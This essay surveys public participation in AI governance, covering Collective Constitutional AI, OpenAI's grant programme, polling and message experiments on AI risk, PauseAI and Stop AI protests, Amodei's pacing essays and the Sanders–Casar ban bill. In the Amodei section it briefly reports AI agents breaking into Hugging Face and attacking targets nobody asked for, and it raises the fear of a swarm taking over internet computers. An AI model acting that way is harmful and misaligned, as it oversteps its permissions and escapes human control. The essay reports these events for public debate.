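Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to shape technology, to let ordinary Americans write one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited a sample of 1,002 people that matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist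 things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution could not change.

Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was, in effect, the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

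score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.81 and be included. One supported by 95% of group A and 70% of group B would score 0.665 and be excluded, even though 82.5% of participants agreed with it if the groups were the same size. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which people most disagree. The public constitution left out both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A method like this would struggle to settle how much risk to accept for what benefit, because people's values differ on that question.

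According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the public constitution and Anthropic's own shared roughly half their concepts and values, and the public one put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The researchers then trained a small model on each. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine social categories tested, such as disability and physical appearance, though the difference was small.

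Little of this reached Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with help from Claude and some outside experts. Hélène Landemore, whose case for inclusive democracy Cremer and Kemp drew on, complains that the public had no part in it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she does credit the company for a 2025 survey in which an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes for AI.

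The Collective Intelligence Project calls exercises of this kind "alignment assemblies". It ran another in June 2023, in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans ranked the risks of AI over two weeks. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* calls OpenAI a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to consider the results and respond. According to the Citizens Foundation, a nonprofit that builds software for public participation, participants wanted regulation and worried about relying too heavily on systems that people do not fully understand. Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI at a roundtable.

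OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team got more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents to support each of its guidelines, including those on how a chatbot should discuss vaccines. But several other teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next, which makes it hard to know which answer a company should follow.

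The company then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to put public input into practice. The team's main result so far came in August 2025, after about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to questions that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) found that their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the company's Model Spec, its rulebook for how models should behave. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI's staff used AI to help draft possible changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants worked alone, without the discussion that defines an assembly, and had no chance to approve the changes. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

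### How much power changes hands

In none of these cases did the company or government have to accept the answer. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such arrangements, the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. At each level an organisation hands over more of a decision:

| Level | What the public gets |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The organisation decides alone. |
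| L1 | Advice. The organisation chooses when to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer. |
| L2 | A default. The public's decision takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3 | A binding decision, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject. |
| L4 | A trigger. A binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model. |
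| L5 | Control of the process, including when and how the public decides. |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at L1. The public proposed principles, but Anthropic and its partner decided which to merge, reword or drop, and Anthropic decided whether to use them in a product. The experiment would have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand on what grounds it could reject a principle, and L3 if it had promised to adopt whatever principles the process produced.

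The scale also applies to governments. Macron's promise to the French convention sounded like L2, because the members wrote draft laws that only parliament or the voters were supposed to be able to block. But the government rewrote the proposals before parliament voted, which is L1. Such a promise gives an assembly little power if the person who made it can quietly withdraw it.

A higher level is not always better. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, reaches L4 because its rulings bind the company, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums do aim to be representative, and two of them drew more than 1,000 people each to discuss generative AI, but they remain at L1. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against binding an organisation to decisions made by people with too little information. Collective Constitutional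 AI would have carried that risk if its results had been binding, because participants cast an average of 34 quick votes each and had no expert briefing.

### Who chooses the question

The most common complaint about these exercises is that the organisers choose the question and can ignore the answer. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes its own method of public deliberation, says OpenAI's grant programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". It argues that OpenAI should have asked how to develop AI democratically instead of how AI could improve democracy. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) did invite teams to work out a democratic process for setting AI's rules, though it did not offer anyone a say in whether to build the systems.

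The later exercises had similar limits. Anthropic asked people to help "pick rules for our AI Chatbot", and OpenAI asked them to rank chatbot answers. Neither company asked whether it should release a more capable model, or how safe a model must be before release. Yet Ovadya and colleagues list such safety thresholds among the decisions that may belong with the public, because they affect outsiders who cannot opt out.

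Organisers can give up some control of the agenda by letting participants write the options. In the June 2023 assembly on AI risk, participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, but those 44 included the five most popular. An assembly's answer would be harder to ignore if a government or company committed in advance to L2 or L3, which it will be more willing to do if the subject suits an assembly. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are good at judging values and acceptable risk, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. They are badly placed to diagnose a technical failure or respond to an emergency, though they could set limits beforehand on what officials may do. In 1976 a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed genetic research, which is a partial precedent for laypeople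 judging acceptable risk.

Supporters of assemblies also argue that they are fairer than protest. A march over-represents people who feel strongly and have time to attend, while a lottery gives a nurse who has never thought about AI the same chance of an invitation as a full-time campaigner. This advantage is real but limited, because people can decline. Fewer than one in a hundred of the texts Taiwan sent out produced a valid reply, and balancing the group by age, gender and region does not correct for differences in interest in AI or trust in the government. OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. Anthropic screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because people in its trial runs had been confused and gone off topic. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used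 ChatGPT by March 2023, but AI will also affect the roughly two in five who had not.

Even an imperfect sample of citizens is a better guide than a crowd of protesters to what the whole country would think, but it has no power to make a company listen. Protesters can raise a question that no company would choose to ask, and make it hard to ignore. Assemblies and protests can also work together, as when Macron set up the climate convention after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun in 2018 over a rise in fuel tax.

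*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help slow the AI race. It was written shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower progress. Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter would rather share a stag but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. AI companies and governments might likewise prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because they do not trust one another to hold back. Landemore and Tang therefore want independent evaluators to check that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and the assembly to act as a witness that all sides can believe.

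The assembly would add legitimacy, but it would have to rely on the evaluators for facts, and Washington and Beijing would both have to accept its conclusions. Landemore earlier proposed a quick consultation through chatbots, which assemblies would later replace. This would be easier to start, but AI companies would run the first stage, and she concedes that their models are not neutral and can flatten the world's moral diversity.

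A worldwide assembly on AI could build on existing efforts. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a global assembly was being set up, though it would deal with climate first. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for including citizens in the next United Nations dialogue on the subject.

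## What does the public think about AI risk, and will it act?

Most Americans who answered polls about AI in late 2026 were worried about it. Polls are quicker than citizens' assemblies and reach more people, but respondents answer without the briefing or discussion that assembly members get. Most polls also measure only opinion (which side people take) and not salience (how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues). Someone may tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, yet vote for a candidate because of her rent policy and never write to a legislator about either issue.

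### Opinion

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

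Answers about extinction depend on the wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Opinion may have moved in the eleven months between the polls, but people can also be concerned about something they think unlikely. "Somewhat likely" might also mean 5% to one respondent and 60% to another.

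The September polls also followed some alarming news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Some of the concern may fade as news coverage does, though the Yahoo poll found that a majority were already worried a year earlier.

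Worry about AI ending humanity was not a left-wing position three years ago, but it is starting to look like one. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. AP-NORC's question about pace shows a similar gap, though majorities of both parties answered "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

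*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Britain, *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,911 adults and held five focus groups. Diffusion's *UK Compass* found that 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 59% were concerned about its effect on mental well-being and 57% worried about personal freedom.

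### Salience

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

When Seismic asked the same people about particular effects of AI, 60% worried about what it would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Concern about losing control of AI has also been around 60% in several polls, so it looks as widespread as the others when each danger gets its own question. But people answering separate questions can say they worry about every danger, and they worry less about extinction when the dangers are compared. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said its September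 poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

Search data also suggest that warnings of extinction had done little to make AI regulation a public issue by September 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues found a small peak in Google searches for "AI extinction" in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by leading researchers. The first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park that November, had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blamed his death on a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure of public concern, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, because they jump with the news and may not lead to action.

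AI has become a bigger political issue since Seismic's ranking about eighteen months ago, largely because of data centres. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about that impact, up from 41% a year earlier. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% opposed building an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Data centres then featured in major races before the November midterms. The public is now paying more attention to a local, physical consequence of AI, but this doesn't necessarily make anyone think harder about superintelligence.

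Voters who do care about AI risk also have no obvious party to vote for. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Two experiments on what moves people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 American adults 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest, so everyone saw each message about three times. In its simplest form, the score from such a test is:

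score = (times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) / times shown

A message that people pick equally often as strongest and weakest scores zero. Because respondents have to choose, they can't rate everything as very worrying.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons did modestly well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, however, so the paper's abstract overstates the result in calling it the lowest theme "across all demographics". Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can lower a theme's score a lot. This happened to mental health, where a message about AI having been "a good therapist" did very poorly and the other two averaged about zero.

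The test ranks the warnings against each other, but without a control group it can't show how persuasive each one is. Even the lowest-ranked warning could persuade many people. The paper offers three explanations for why warnings about extinction do badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three effects come from research on other subjects, and the authors say they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects apply to AI.

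Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran the other main experiment, a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. The Lab registered its design beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. According to the Lab's account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, it tested 11 arguments, on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, and then measured how willing people were to act. On the resulting index, the environmental argument scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

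The index compares the arguments with one another, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants had signed by the end. That total covers people who read about various harms, so it does not show how many signatures any one argument produced.

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The Lab randomised the arguments and not the emotions, so this does not show that campaigners should try to make people angrier. People who were already inclined to act may simply have been quicker to anger. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that the Lab found autonomous weapons the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but the environment ranked first for willingness to act.

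Messages about jobs did best in the American experiment but came well behind environmental ones in the British experiment. One reason is that the American test had no environmental message. Another may be that, as in Seismic's focus groups, people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect their own with politics, and often think it is up to them to retrain. By contrast, a data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, so worried residents can attend a meeting and blame an official. In Stone's British research, the most persuasive of five policy messages likewise named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages about extinction might do better if campaigners could tie them to a decision that ordinary people can influence.

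Both groups have interests in the subject that could bias their findings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors, two of whom work for Seismic. Social Change Lab lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors in a proposal on the funding site Manifund, and that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration gives the trial some protection against bias. The two teams also used different methods in different countries and both found extinction the weakest theme, which is reassuring.

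But a movement can grow without persuading the average person. An argument that bores most of the public could still recruit one per cent of American adults, which is more than 2.5 million people. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in AI safety to act, though they think such people are unusual. They identify two groups in Seismic's survey that worry about AI and are more likely than average to take civic action. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. The "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and more affluent and worry more about society. Neither experiment was designed to find the argument that would turn a few thousand people into committed organisers.

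The paper advises starting with concerns about jobs and children, then pressing for remedies that would also cover catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. It acknowledges that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots.

### From willingness to action

People are more likely to say they would join a march than to go on one, because saying so is easy and going takes an afternoon. One extra marcher also barely changes the effect, so even someone who badly wants the march to succeed can sensibly leave it to others. Surveys also raise the issue with people who were not thinking about it, and some of them will give the answer that sounds public-spirited.

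Research on climate change, which has a longer record of such tests, shows two ways they can mislead. An experiment on 13,000 Americans, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, found that messages could change people's beliefs without increasing their donations to environmental causes. People are also poor judges of what will move them. In a study described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said they would respond best to gentle, polite messages, but when the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told readers what to do worked better. This is a particular problem for the American test of AI messages, which relied entirely on people's judgement of what would make them act.

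Social Change Lab's petition is better evidence because people actually signed it, but signing is very easy, and those asked had just spent time reading about the harms of AI. Outside a study, people have to hear about a petition before they can sign it. *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (Asplen-Taylor, 2026), a petition British residents could sign to back a bill then before Parliament, had 32 signatures while it was still open. One obscure petition is weak evidence, but turnout at marches is also low. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, counted about 300 people at a February 2026 march in London, which it called the largest protest yet devoted to AI risk. The Lab had warned in its funding proposal that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise anyone in real life.

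### Does the public already back a pause?

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. The Lab's proposal said that polls consistently show majorities in favour of pausing risky AI research. The polls of late 2026 support a weaker claim, because people who think AI is developing too fast might want a pause, but they might equally want stricter testing, slower releases or fewer data centres. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. This doesn't show that they oppose a pause, since someone who opposes stopping AI for good could accept stopping for six months.

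Most of these questions also don't mention a trade-off. In AP-NORC's poll, about 80% gave high priority to human control and about 50% to technological innovation. Those shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of adults must have given high priority to both, and a pause would force them to choose. In October 2025 Gallup did include a trade-off, and 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. This is the best evidence that people still support regulation when faced with a trade-off, but it concerns rules that slow development, not a halt.

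In a fairer test, pollsters would describe a specific law, such as a one-year ban on training more capable models, and tell respondents that it might delay new medicines and that China might not stop. They would then ask whether respondents would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked because the candidate opposed the ban. Politicians who expect money from the AI industry have little reason to fear the 64% of people who think AI is moving too fast unless some of those people would answer yes.

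## Who has protested against AI because it might end humanity?

Very few of the people who worry about AI have ever joined a protest about extinction. The campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including many leading AI scientists and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop voluntarily. No leading company stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months after the letter was published.

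### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in May 2023 to campaign for a halt. PauseAI lists 15 protests over the next nine months, including two that it did not officially run. Activists gathered outside DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and the United Nations in New York, and at Bletchley Park during the first AI safety summit. The early protests were small and polite. For one outside DeepMind, the organisers hoped for up to 30 people and planned to chat with employees, hand out badges and perhaps wear costumes. By May 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI could coordinate protests in 13 countries before the next summit, in Seoul.

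PauseAI is now a federation. A Dutch foundation, established in February 2024 according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, coordinates the national branches and gives new ones their initial funding. Branches such as those in Britain, France and Germany then have to raise their own money. Maxime Fournes runs the international body. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate charity that works with the others only informally.

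PauseAI UK describes the goal as a worldwide pause, supervised by an international AI Safety Agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Governments could enforce the pause through the supply of advanced chips, which depends on very few companies. Any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman AI, so countries that feared missing out on its benefits would have bargaining power. Once researchers had solved alignment, the agency would control every such AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement.

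The plan is surprising from people who object to a few companies deciding everyone's future, because it would give an unelected agency more power than any company has today. Its main safeguard is the veto, which would belong to governments, not directly to citizens.

PauseAI works hard to look respectable. Its code of conduct bars protesters from verbal and physical aggression, and Transformer reports that members may not break the law in the group's name. The British branch stays out of party politics and keeps its tone measured, partly because many of its members have never campaigned before. Protests are a smaller part of the work than they appear, since volunteers spend much of their time writing to politicians and journalists, asking for meetings and teaching others to do the same.

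PauseAI operates on very little money. Excluding the separate American group, it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and its British branch costs about £100,000 a year. Coefficient Giving expects to give away more than 1,600 times PauseAI's three-year total in 2026 alone. In mid-2026, PauseAI's international body had enough money to last until October.

### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

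Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. They wanted a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, whereas PauseAI would allow development to resume once it was safe. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, as suffragettes and civil rights activists did. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence in late 2025, after an alleged threat by a Stop AI activist sent OpenAI's offices into lockdown.

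In September 2025 Reichstadter began a roughly month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside DeepMind at around the same time, and there was another hunger strike in India. Trazzi told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest he had attended was too easy to ignore, and that putting pressure on a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more capable models if its rivals did too. That is a much easier promise to make than a pause on its own, since the company would have to stop only if everyone else agreed. Hassabis did not make this promise during the strike.

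The Future of Life Institute made a broader appeal that October. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The 2023 letter had sought a pause mainly so that experts could agree on safety rules. The 2025 statement also required public support, but did not specify how to measure it.

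### The marches of 2026

The February 2026 march in London went from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI UK counted about 300 marchers. About half came with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the existing harms of AI, so only about 150 came with PauseAI UK, which focuses on future, more powerful AI. The total therefore overstates how many people would march about extinction alone. PauseAI UK considers the march a successful alliance between camps that have historically been opposed.

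In March, Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a march between AI companies' offices in San Francisco. He used it to put his demand from the hunger strike to several companies at once, asking each chief executive to commit to a pause if the others would.

By the autumn, campaigners were concentrating on pressing governments for an international agreement. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people rallied by the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before the German government's digital summit. The protesters wanted Germany to start negotiations with other EU members and partners such as Britain. The German branch has 15 local groups, and 153 professors have backed its appeal for an agreement, which is unusually strong academic support for such a small group. The March for an AI Treaty followed on 14 November, and PauseAI UK marched through London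 again a week later.

Reports of the size of that London march range from hundreds, in Anadolu's Albanian-language *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* ("The risk of human extinction"), to around 1,000, in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, told Anadolu that he knew his fears sounded like science fiction, but that many experts shared them. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems.

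The difference between the two counts matters because PauseAI UK's strategy depends on growth. Earlier in 2026, the group wrote that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to about 730 by late November. A turnout of 1,000 would be ahead of the trend, and 400 would be well behind it.

PauseAI UK imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Even from the higher figure of 1,000, reaching a million would take ten doublings, or almost six years at seven months each. Many of the marchers think superintelligence will arrive sooner. However, PauseAI UK's scenario relies on a sudden surge rather than steady growth. In it, a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms millions of people, and volunteers who are already organised send them the sign-up page. This plan is hard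 to test in advance, because turnout would be low before the disaster even if the plan were sound.

Its other scenario needs only 10,000 dedicated volunteers, who would lobby politicians as relentlessly as the American sugar industry does. This looks more achievable, particularly because Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". But the volunteers can't warn a politician that jobs in the district will disappear, as a sugar company can. They have to convince the politician that they will change their votes over the risk of extinction, and polls give little sign yet that many people would.

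### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2026 the protesters gained allies within the AI industry. In early June, Anthropic called for AI companies to slow or suspend development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. Around the same time, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

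The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, said Hassabis was among the AI leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down. That support is close to what Trazzi had sought with his fast less than a year earlier, but it is not a promise, and there is no evidence that the fast influenced Hassabis.

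Jacob Coxon was much less diplomatic when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years training models, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to go faster, but did not accuse either of faking it. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also made the argument from consent, saying that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

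The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence than the percentage, because he leads that work and had reason to present it favourably.

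Campaigners reacted within days. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree at Leicester on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon quit. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that by 17 September, protesters had taken Hubinger's estimate to Downing Street and demanded stronger safeguards.

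Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers. His plan has three parts:

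1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

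Amodei said that this does not mean halting the training of models. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is a good objection to the 2023 letter if a pause is useful only for alignment research. But campaigners also want time for governments to write laws and negotiate a treaty, which takes years however capable the models are. Amodei considers coordination between companies and between countries the hardest steps, and both might be further along if governments had started on them in 2023. A short pause that year might equally have used up the political will for a longer one later.

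Amodei published a second essay around the beginning of December. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the essay's five principles for legislation, which include outside testing and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic's plan is now much more specific than the protesters' demands, but it still allows companies to keep building.

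### Experts against the public?

Experts and ordinary citizens both disagree among themselves about whether to race, slow down or stop, so it is hard to describe September's dispute as one between experts and the public. Protesters marched because a researcher had resigned, and they quoted another researcher's estimate on the way. Speakers at PauseAI's first conference in 2025 included David Krueger, the Montreal professor who complained about the field's isolation from mainstream science. On the other side, Trump, an elected president, told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and he opposed what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

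The experts who want to slow down have mixed motives too. Amodei says companies would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown, and he acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hyping the danger and seeking rules that suit it. A limit that applied to everyone could well help whichever company was ahead when the limit began. It is harder to suspect self-interest in employees who support an outright ban on what their employers are trying to build, or in Coxon, who left the industry.

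The old contrast still holds for power. Amodei could simply decide to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic, whereas Rehman has to persuade somebody else to act. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six staff of the nonprofit METR had this access by mid-October. Amodei also writes that society must have a say in "how this technology is used", which is a narrower demand than that of Coxon and the protesters, who want a say in whether companies build it at all.

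### What the campaigns have to show for it

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest any national legislature has come to the protesters' demands. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would:

- permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
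- pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules;
- require companies to submit plans to that department before development and get its approval before public release;
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly. The definition covers any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Reason objects that this would criminalize AI that already exists (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's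 AI*, 2026). Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous might accept that result, but it would make the bill harder to pass.

Congress has not passed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

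There is stronger evidence that insiders influenced the bill than that protesters did. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, and Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them continue. Two months later, a congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Protests may still have helped by showing politicians that some voters cared, but nobody has produced evidence that they changed what Sanders or Casar did.

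PauseAI UK has more direct evidence of access to politicians. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Hassabis, signed by 63 British politicians, criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK hints that the letter led to this. The timing fits, and embarrassment in the press could plausibly make a company change its behaviour, but Google may have intended to give access anyway.

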